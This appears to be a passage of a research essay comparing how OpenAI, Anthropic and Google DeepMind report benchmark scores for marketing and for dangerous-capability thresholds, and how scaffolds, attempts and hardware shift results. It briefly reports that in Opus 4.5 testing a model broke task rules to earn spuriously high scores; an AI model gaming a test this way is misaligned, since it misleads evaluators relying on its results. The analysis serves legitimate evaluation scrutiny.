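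ChatGPT agent, released in July, combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser. In its system card, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges, removing some that were trivial or did not test anything meaningful. OpenAI also treated the agent as High in biology, as it has treated later models in the GPT-5 family. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse, and a reputation for helping to make weapons does not attract customers. OpenAI accepted the rating despite these strong commercial reasons to avoid it, which counts against the idea that it skews its results whenever crossing a threshold would hurt its business.

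GPT-5 came out on 7 August. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI called it state of the art on the main coding benchmarks, with 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It again left out 23 of the 500 tasks, and this time critics objected, because a few points could decide which company had the best coding model. Counting all 23 as failures gives

74.9% × 477 / 500 ≈ 71.5%

and counting them all as successes gives about 76.1%. The lower figure is the right one for a cautious buyer comparing GPT-5 with a model that attempted all 500 tasks. It is probably too harsh as an estimate of GPT-5's ability, since OpenAI's stated reason for using the subset was that it had validated those tasks on its own infrastructure, and a model can't be blamed for a test that doesn't run.

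The omission hardly matters to a safety reviewer, because no threshold in OpenAI's framework depends on whether a model fixes 71% or 75% of these bugs. OpenAI had also used the same subset in its system cards since January. It later left out a much larger share of another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs. On the GPT-5.2 launch page, OpenAI reported a score of 74.6% after excluding 40 of the 237 tasks because they did not run on its infrastructure. If GPT-5.2 had failed all 40, its score would have been 62%.

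OpenAI also got a chart wrong in its GPT-5 launch presentation. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning was taller than the bar for o3, even though its printed score was lower than o3's 69.1%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the mistake and said the version on the website was correct. The error made the new model look better, but anyone who read the numbers could see it, so it more likely came from careless checking than from an intent to deceive.

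### Separate tests by December

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, followed on 18 December by GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for long programming tasks. In the card for the second model, *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI assessed self-improvement with four tests, and SWE-bench Verified was not among them. The two launch pages and the card have no coding or research benchmark in common:

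| Test | GPT-5.2 launch | GPT-5.2-Codex launch | Self-improvement section of the GPT-5.2-Codex card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.4% | Not mentioned |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Not mentioned | 64% | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI PRs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| MLE-bench, 30 competitions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
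| PaperBench, 10 papers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Highest of any OpenAI model |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, covers four programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether an agent can do jobs such as compiling code or setting up a server. The Codex scores on both benchmarks come from SiliconANGLE's report on the launch, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025).

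OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified off the charts on the GPT-5.2 page but still advertised the score in the text, as "our new high of 80%", and in two tables. It also told customers that SWE-Bench Pro aimed to be more resistant to contamination, mildly hinting in public at what it had written in the deep research card ten months earlier. Two months after the GPT-5.2 page, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified altogether.

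Dropping the benchmark from the self-improvement section made sense, since a score as high as 80% could not help rule out a High rating. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, by contrast, is very hard and unusually close to real research. It consists of 20 problems that OpenAI's staff ran into, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of the failed work, and has to explain what went wrong. However, 20 problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that solved one would score 5%, but its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

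OpenAI had also reduced the other tests, from 75 Kaggle competitions to 30 and from 20 papers to ten. It chose the competitions from those with less than 50 gigabytes of data and a limited running time, and the papers from those that needed less than 10 gigabytes. The smaller tests are cheaper to run, but readers can't compare their results with the earlier ones.

OpenAI concluded from these results that it could "rule this out", meaning the possibility that GPT-5.2-Codex was equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. In April it had written only that poor results suggested o3 and o4-mini lacked the necessary abilities. The firmer conclusion needs stronger evidence, and OpenAI again did not give the score at which it would have decided differently. It ran PaperBench at the highest level of reasoning effort, as it did most of the benchmarks on the GPT-5.2 launch page, so lower reasoning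 effort did not hold the model back in this safety test.

Using separate benchmarks for advertising and for judging danger also has a drawback, because OpenAI has no commercial reason to find the best scaffold for tests that customers never see. When GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower on MLE-bench than the previous month's model, customers were unlikely to complain.

OpenAI had also begun using a different safety test in its advertising. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), the launch page, charted the model's results on professional hacking challenges and described a third "jump in capability" in a row. In the system card, OpenAI used the same challenges to help judge whether the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, and concluded that it hadn't. In this case, OpenAI told customers about the rising danger as well as the ability, and said it was planning as though each new model could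 reach High.

### Whether OpenAI advertised MLE-bench or PaperBench

The evidence that OpenAI used MLE-bench or PaperBench to advertise models is much weaker than the evidence that it used SWE-bench Verified this way. Neither benchmark appears in the text of the launch pages for deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI announced both benchmarks on its website when it published them, but the announcements promoted its research rather than a product.

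The simplest explanation for leaving these scores out is that they were too low to impress customers. A customer who read that deep research won medals in 11% of Kaggle competitions, or that o3 earned 18% of the marks for replicating papers, would probably have thought less of the product. This fits Milgrom's model, in which a salesman shows only his most favourable results.

At OpenAI in 2025, only SWE-bench Verified was clearly used both to advertise models and to judge whether they were dangerous. MLE-bench and PaperBench were safety tests that outsiders could also run. MLE-bench has lasted the longest in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI still listed it under self-improvement in the 2026 card for GPT-5.5, next to a new test called Monorepo-Bench and an internal test of debugging research.

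## Case reports: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used SWE-bench Verified both to advertise its models and to judge whether they were dangerous. But it used only the benchmark's longest tasks for the safety assessment, and it published the score that would count as a pass. Google DeepMind seems to have used one test to advertise its models' coding ability and another to judge whether they could speed up AI research.

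### Two sets of scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, together with Claude Code, its first coding agent. The launch page, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), has a chart in which the model scores highest on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported scores of 63.7% for single attempts and 70.3% with extra computation.

For the lower score, the model worked through each task in one session with three simple tools for running commands, editing files and writing down a plan. For the higher score, it made several attempts at each task in parallel. Anthropic discarded the attempts that broke the project's existing tests, then used a separate scoring model to pick the best of the rest. It did not use the benchmark's hidden tests to choose, so this was a legitimate way to use the model, though customers would have needed their own way to rank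 the attempts.

Both scores cover 489 of the 500 tasks. On the other 11, even the correct solution failed on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic listed those tasks by name and wrote that it counted them as failures in its ordinary score to match the official leaderboard. Counting them that way would lower the score from 63.7% to 62.3%.

In the system card, Anthropic reported 23% for the same model on a "hard subset" of 42 tasks from the same benchmark. Estimates OpenAI collected when it built the benchmark put each of these tasks at more than an hour. The full set has 45 such tasks, and the other three presumably didn't run properly. Anthropic's pass mark was an average above 50%, or more than 21 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.65 tasks.

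Anthropic relied on this result to conclude that the model had not reached the lower threshold in its policy, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the standard for protecting weights from criminals by the time a model reached that threshold. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under a weaker standard, so a pass would have made the release harder to reconcile with that aim.

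### Why 64% and 23% can both be right

The 42 long tasks make up less than 9% of the 489. A model could fail all of them and still score 91% on the launch page. If Anthropic used similar setups for the two tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the shorter tasks was about

(0.637 × 489 − 9.65) / (489 − 42) ≈ 68%

The model fixed about two-thirds of the short problems and a quarter of the long ones. A customer with mostly short problems should look at the launch score, but a safety reviewer should care more about results on the long problems, because research projects take much longer than an hour.

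The subset does not match the policy's wording exactly. A task that takes an hour and a quarter falls short of the two-to-eight-hour range, although OpenAI's estimates were for experienced engineers and Anthropic's policy concerns entry-level ones, who would probably be slower. The range of work is also narrow, since every task is a change to one of a dozen Python projects. Neither problem matters much for ruling out an ability, because a model that fails most of these tasks would presumably fail at longer and more varied ones too.

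Unfair tests are a bigger problem. Anthropic checked that a known correct solution passed each task, but this doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions. If the tests for ten of the 42 tasks rejected most correct solutions, a model would have to solve about two-thirds of the other 32 to pass.

### Whether Anthropic tried as hard in the safety test

In a post about an earlier model, Anthropic wrote that SWE-bench measures an entire "agent" rather than a model in isolation. The setup therefore matters as much in the safety test as on the launch page. In the card, Anthropic described the setup only in general terms. It gave the model "various tools", studied its failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, and experimented with techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. It did not say which of these it used on the hard subset, or whether the model reasoned at length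 before acting.

Anthropic averaged single attempts on the hard subset, so the comparable launch score is 63.7%. The 70.3% score used extra computation, and Anthropic published no hard-subset score using that method, but its effect can be roughly estimated. Across the 489 tasks, extra computation let the model solve about 32 of the 178 tasks it had otherwise failed, or 18%. If it had done the same for 18% of the failed tasks in the hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved about 15.5 of the 42 tasks, or 37%, still well short of a pass.

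The same calculation gives a different result for the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. *Introducing Claude 4* describes Opus 4 as "the best coding model in the world". Anthropic reported in their system card that Opus 4 solved 16.6 of the 42 hard tasks on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4.

| Model | Launch page, single attempts | Launch page, extra computation | Hard subset, as reported | Hard subset, rough estimate with extra computation |
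|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 23% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 37% | 54% |

The estimates in the last column put both Claude 4 models over the 50% pass mark. They could easily be too high, because choosing among several attempts only helps if one of them is right, and a model may fail every time on the hardest tasks. But the estimates show that the result could have depended on the setup, and Anthropic was already using the better setup for advertising.

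Passing would probably have changed little for Opus 4, because Anthropic released it with the stronger protections anyway, as a precaution, and had already begun testing for the next threshold, AI R&D-4. The company therefore had little apparent reason to hold the score down.

Opus 4 had passed the other test for the lower mark. In this task, designed by METR, a model writes a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a large file. To pass, Anthropic required an F1 score of 80% in at least 20% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score in four of 30 trials (13%) and Opus 4 in 15 of 46 (33%). Anthropic then called the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". That description is correct, but readers can easily miss that a pass is also some evidence that the model has the ability being tested.

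### The dispute over elicitation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, argued that Anthropic had underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His clearest example is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR built and gave to human experts. Anthropic ran four of the tasks and scored the model on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is an expert's solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, which Anthropic described as "well below human performance".

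In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman compared that figure with two scores for the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had got 0.21 and METR had got 0.51 on the same tasks. Using METR's setup instead of Anthropic's thus added 0.30 to the older model's score, ten times as much as Anthropic's score rose with the new model. Anthropic wrote in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but it did not print METR's score, so most readers would not have known how large the gap was.

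Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference. Differences in scoring or time limits could also explain some of it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained the same 0.30 from METR's setup, it would have scored about 0.54, still only about halfway from the starting solution to the expert's. The conclusion that it couldn't do a wide range of such work might well still have held, but the 0.24 is weak evidence for it, because an older model had scored twice as much when someone else tested it. Anthropic said it hoped to reduce the differences in a future release, but the Claude 4 card does not list RE-Bench among its autonomy tests.

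Another result in the Claude 4 card is further evidence that setup affects scores. On a private set of machine-learning and alignment research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for the older model. All of the scores were well below 0.6, and Anthropic had decided in advance that it could rule out AI R&D-4 for scores below that level.

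Stein-Perlman also objected to giving a model only one attempt at each task. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeded, because it expected that a model that succeeds one time in ten could easily be made much more reliable. Under that rule, a 23% average on the hard subset could have become anything from 23%, if the model always solved the same tasks, to about 93%, if it had a 23% chance on every task. Anthropic had records of 20 attempts per task and could have reported the ten-attempt score.

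OpenAI argued for single attempts on SWE-bench Verified because extra attempts help little if the user can't tell which one worked. Anthropic made the same argument in the Claude 4 card about a set of hard biology questions, preferring the average score to the best of 30 attempts. In hacking tests it allowed up to 30 attempts, which makes sense because a hacker knows when an attack has worked.

Coding falls somewhere between these cases. The best evidence is on Anthropic's launch page, where Anthropic gained almost seven points by discarding attempts that broke existing tests and ranking the rest, without seeing the hidden tests. Users can therefore pick out some of the good attempts, though probably far fewer than the ten-attempt rule assumes. A hard-subset score using the launch page's selection method would have been a fair compromise and the most informative number to publish.

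Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to either objection. The closest it has come to an answer on RE-Bench is the remark about infrastructure in the original card.

### The hard subset in later models

Anthropic kept the hard subset and the 50% pass mark as its models improved. In August 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18.4 of the tasks, up from 16.6 for Opus 4. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a section on the subset, and the model's launch page again featured a chart showing it leading SWE-bench Verified.

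Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to passing the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports scores of 80.9% on all 500 tasks and 21 out of 45 (47%) on the hard subset. Anthropic called the hard-subset score "just below" the threshold, which the model would have passed by solving two more tasks.

The subset had grown from 42 tasks to 45, presumably because Anthropic had got the missing three to run. The change could look convenient, since 21 is a larger share of 42, but even if Opus 4.5 had failed all three extra tasks, it would have scored exactly 50% on the old subset, and the rule required more than that. (This assumes that 21 is an exact average. Anthropic gave decimals for earlier models.)

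In the earlier worked example, a developer shading its results would report scores just below a threshold it had reason to stay under, and 47% against a pass mark of 50% fits that pattern. But in the same card, Anthropic reported passes that it could easily have avoided. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the private research tasks, just over the limit of 0.6, and a company that wanted to stay under its limits would be unlikely to publish that score. The model also passed most of the tests in another set, which required it to make machine-learning code run faster or perform better.

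Anthropic seems to have tried hard to get high scores from Opus 4.5. It tested several saved versions of the model and, for many of the dangerous abilities, reported the score of whichever version did best. It found that it had pushed too hard in one code-optimisation task, where its scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. This often led the model to break the task's rules and earn "spuriously high scores". Anthropic dropped the affected versions of the task.

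With most of the automated tests at or near their limits, Anthropic based its decision partly on human judgement. It surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of Claude Code, and none thought Opus 4.5 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, which it now described as "a very high threshold". It added that a model with highly effective scaffolding might not be far from it.

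Outsiders were told to watch for this pattern, in which a company gives less weight to its benchmarks once its models do well on them. It is less suspicious here than it would be at OpenAI. Anthropic had said in advance that scores above 0.6 would lead to closer scrutiny but would not be decisive. It had also promised to write the risk report that AI R&D-4 requires for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached that threshold. This removed most of the benefit of staying below it. However, the survey relied on Anthropic's own staff, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

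By the end of 2025, Anthropic had not declared the hard subset saturated, and it still included the subset in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026. By then the company was also turning to measures of its own research work.

The Opus 4.5 card made the benchmark's double use explicit. Anthropic had left general capability results out of its previous five cards and published them on launch pages. It included the launch results in this one, so the card contains both the 80.9% and the 47%. Anthropic explained that many capability tests, such as those for coding, are "directly relevant to safety testing."

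### Google DeepMind's separate tests

Google's Gemini models were tested on the same coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Beebom reported a score of 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. A month later, heise online's *AI long-distance runner* reported 63.2% for the same model in its coverage of Anthropic's comparison with its rivals. In November, Anthropic's table for Opus 4.5 listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. These figures presumably came from Google's own announcements.

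For its safety evaluations, Google DeepMind had only one test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman, and first reported a score of about 0.15 on it. He does not name the test, but it was almost certainly not SWE-bench Verified, because a Gemini model that fixed more than 60% of the bugs in that benchmark would not have scored 0.15 on it.

Google DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72. If the score is a simple success rate, and each attempt is independent, a model with a 15% chance of success would need about eight attempts to reach 72%:

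1 − (1 − 0.15)^8 ≈ 73%

The jump is much larger than the gap between any two Claude models on the hard subset. A reviewer who saw only the 0.15 figure would have thought the model was far below expert level. To its credit, Google DeepMind made the correction itself, even though the correction made the model look more dangerous.

A separate safety test has some advantages. Google has little commercial reason to train its models for a test it doesn't use in marketing, so the company would find a high score harder to dismiss as inflated. It can also choose a test with tasks closer to research than to fixing a reported bug.

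The main disadvantage is that outsiders lose a way to check the results. The estimates for Claude Opus 4 were possible only because Anthropic had published launch scores on the same benchmark with two setups. Nobody could tell from Gemini's launch scores that 0.15 understated what the model could do with more attempts.

A higher score from someone who tried harder exposes a poorly run safety test. That score can come from the developer's marketing or, if the test is public, from an independent tester. RE-Bench played no visible part in selling Claude, but readers learned from METR's result how weak Anthropic's scores on it were. If a test is private, or nobody else has run it on the same model, outsiders have to rely on the developer to notice its own mistake.

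### The three developers compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark for advertising and for judging AI research risk | Yes, until it left SWE-bench Verified out of a self-improvement assessment in December 2025 | Yes, but the safety test used only the 42 to 45 longest tasks | Apparently not |
| Published pass mark | No | Yes, above 50% on the hard subset and 0.6 on private research tasks | None for hacking, according to Stein-Perlman; unclear for AI research |
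| Setup disclosed | Often in detail, including the scaffold, the number of attempts and the tasks left out | In detail on launch pages, in general terms in system cards | Unclear, apart from the later change to several attempts |

Anthropic therefore used a benchmark for both purposes, as OpenAI had, and each company left out something readers need. OpenAI explained how it had obtained 61% for o3-mini but never said what score would have worried it. Anthropic did commit itself to a threshold, 50%, but described the test too loosely for anyone to repeat it exactly. Outsiders can still run the hard subset, since the tasks and time estimates are public, and find out whether a better scaffold takes a model past that threshold.

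## Experiments: how much the test setup changes a score

Researchers can measure how a test setup affects a score by changing one part of it, such as the scaffold, the number of attempts or the time limit, while keeping the model and the tasks the same. On coding and research benchmarks, a single change has often moved a score by ten points or more, and a developer could truthfully publish either score. These experiments measure how much the choice of setup can change a score, but they can't show why a developer chose its setup.

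### How far luck can move a score

Part of any difference between two scores is luck. Suppose a model scores 50% on the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used, and treat those tasks as a random sample of similar bugs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having drawn these bugs and not others, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 477) ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 percentage points. The model's true success rate on such bugs is then probably within 4.5 points of 50%. If two models each took a different set of 477 tasks, a gap of up to about six points could be luck. Comparisons on the same tasks are more precise, because both models face the same easy and hard bugs.

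o3-mini's scores of 39% and 61% differ by nearly ten standard errors. OpenAI's launch chart showed o3-mini ahead of o1 by 0.4 points, which is less than a fifth of a standard error.

Scores also change when testers rerun the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on all 500 tasks, with two scaffolds and two "temperature" settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. It repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. That is less than 2.3 because a model solves some tasks every time and fails others every time.

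The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a tester who ran it once could have published any score in that range. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. OpenAI averaged four or five attempts per task in its system cards, and averaging four runs halves this kind of noise.

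### The scaffold

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it pointed out how much scaffolds can affect scores. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text and added it to the prompt, and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. This was not a controlled experiment, but the scaffold is by far the most likely cause of the tenfold difference. OpenAI concluded that safety assessors should allow for improvements that outsiders might make to a model's scaffold, and should keep repeating their tests.

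Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models with two scaffolds: a minimal one they had written themselves and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Devstral-2, from the French company Mistral, averaged 63.5% with the minimal scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore scored about twice as high as DeepSWE-preview with the minimal scaffold, but almost the same with R2E-Gym. Scores varied far too little between runs to explain this.

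Temperature also affected scores, but only for some models. Setting it to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with the minimal scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has reported similar effects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), published on its website, argues that the scaffold determines a score as much as the model does. It cites GPT-4o, which scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Epoch AI reported in a later newsletter on why benchmarking is hard that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The Decoder read the newsletter's chart as showing scores from about 55% to 72% for the two models across three scaffolds.

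Brand and Denain's claim seems fair for models released around the same time, where a change of scaffold can easily reverse the ranking, but it is too strong over longer periods. OpenAI's best published score on the benchmark rose from 33% in August 2024 to 80% in December 2025. Better scaffolds presumably contributed to the rise, but no scaffold in these experiments made that much difference to a single model.

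Leaderboards can't fully separate the model's effect on a score from the scaffold's, because nobody has run every model with every scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, but many model-scaffold combinations have no attempts at all.

### Outsiders who reran the tests

The best-known dispute over a rerun concerned OpenAI's o1. In early 2025 Alejandro Cuadron, an AI researcher, reported that o1 solved about 30% of SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI had published 48.9%. The gap is about eight standard errors. The Decoder attributed the gap to the different scaffolds. OpenAI had used Agentless, which follows fixed steps, while Cuadron had used OpenHands, which lets the model decide what to do next.

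Cuadron said OpenHands had been the gold standard at the time and OpenAI had chosen not to use it. He suspected Agentless favours models that have memorised solutions. His result can't show this, since a model that was merely bad at using tools would also do worse with OpenHands. OpenAI also had a documented reason for choosing Agentless. Months before it released o1, it had found Agentless to be the best public scaffold for GPT-4o. Logan Kilpatrick, who had recently left OpenAI for Google, called for better tests and more openness about methods but did not suspect deliberate deception.

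In February, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They reported that o1 scored 29.1% with high reasoning effort and 21.0% with low effort, both in OpenHands. In 4,018 records of attempts by 19 models, they found that reasoning models often kept planning when they should have tried something. Some models also issued a string of commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or gave up because they predicted failure. Models that showed more of this behavior solved fewer tasks. If this explanation is right, Agentless helped o1 because the model didn't have to decide when to act, wait or stop.

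The outsiders also had an interest in the result. Xingyao Wang, a co-author, is an OpenHands developer. Two months later, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) advertised OpenHands with a score on the same benchmark.

Both figures for o1 can be right. A customer who planned to give o1 some tools and let it work on its own should have expected a score nearer 30%. A safety reviewer should have used the 48.9%, because it shows what the model could do with suitable help. OpenAI gave reviewers almost the same figure, 48%, in the o3-mini system card.

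Epoch AI's rerun of DeepSeek's R1-0528 fell even further short. Brand and Denain got 33% with Epoch's own tools, whereas DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with Agentless. They noted that some models often failed to call Epoch's tools correctly, which ended the attempt. When Epoch replaced its scaffold in February 2026 and retested the main models, their performance improved "significantly", according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch, rather than the developers, was therefore probably responsible for some of the earlier shortfalls.

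The choice of tasks explains much less of the difference in scores, as with OpenAI's set of 477 tasks. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, but removing them would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Reruns by outsiders have also produced higher scores than the developer's, as METR's did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench. If the tasks and scoring match, a higher score shows that the developer's test missed some of what the model can do, whereas a lower one may only mean that the outsider didn't know how to run the model.

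### More attempts and more time on MLE-bench

OpenAI's own researchers measured several of these effects when they built MLE-bench. They gave GPT-4o three public scaffolds and 24 hours for each Kaggle competition:

| Scaffold | Runs of the whole benchmark | Attempts that won a medal (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 36 | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| OpenHands | 3 | 4.4% ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | 3 | 0.8% ± 0.5 |

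AIDE's lead over OpenHands is almost three standard errors and its lead over MLAB is about eleven, so neither is likely to be luck. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can perform "dramatically" differently on such tasks depending on the scaffold.

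Extra attempts helped even more. o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight, an estimate based on 16 runs. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview, a newer and stronger model, with one. If o1-preview's chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have won medals in about 77% of them. It evidently did well in some competitions and had almost no chance in many others.

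Bug-fixing scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

More time made less difference. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24, it won medals in 11.8% of competitions, up from 8.7%. They also let it produce ten times as many candidate solutions, so the gain may not come from time alone. The gain is also somewhat uncertain because they apparently ran this test only three times, and their other three-run results have standard errors of up to two percentage points. GPT-4o won most of its medals in the first few hours, and its total sometimes fell later because AIDE did not always pick GPT-4o's best solution.

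Hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. In the logs the researchers read, it never tried to use the second processor.

### Stopping agents from giving up on PaperBench

On PaperBench, most models stopped well before their 12 hours were up. The researchers therefore built a second scaffold that removed the option to finish early and told the model to work in small steps. They compared it with the basic scaffold on all 20 papers, with three runs per paper in the main experiment:

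| Model | Basic scaffold | Scaffold that prevents early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% ± 0.3 | 24.4% ± 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% ± 0.8 | 16.1% ± 0.1 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% ± 0.2 | 8.5% ± 0.8 |

The new scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but it lowered Claude's by almost five points, putting it behind o1. All three changes are at least six standard errors, though the standard errors are rough because they were estimated from so few runs. Claude had rarely stopped early, so it had less to gain. Starace and colleagues suspected that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have regained its lead if they had removed the option to stop and changed nothing else.

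A tester could therefore have made either company's model look better at replicating research by choosing one of two reasonable scaffolds. Using the same scaffold for every model underrates the models it doesn't suit. For a safety assessment, it would be better to try several scaffolds and report each model's best score.

Tripling the time limit to 36 hours raised o1's score by only another 1.6 points. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour o1 attempt cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, so trying several scaffolds and time limits soon becomes expensive.

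### Reasoning effort and computer memory

Developers usually advertise scores from a high reasoning setting, but more reasoning does not always help an agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, though it had raised o1's score by eight points in Cuadron's comparison. A safety test that runs a model at maximum effort may therefore still underestimate what the model can do.

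The computer that runs the test can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended limits. With no limits, the score was six points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

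Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the model could succeed with methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. When Anthropic gave the model up to five times as much memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of any lead under three points unless the setups match.

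### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Improvements in models have not reduced how much the choice of test setup can change a score. One of the largest effects so far was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. It does not test AI research, but OpenAI has used it in advertising.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest messages when the history got too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much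 text.

This was good elicitation work, and OpenAI reported nothing similar after o3-mini scored zero on OpenAI PRs. Two cases eighteen months apart don't establish a pattern, but they fit the suggestion that companies fix a bad test setup sooner when it makes a product look weak in public.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that are not public:

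| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other, but these come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points when both harnesses are run at maximum effort, and over 80 points at low effort. The maximum-effort test cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and about $17,000 with the higher-scoring one.

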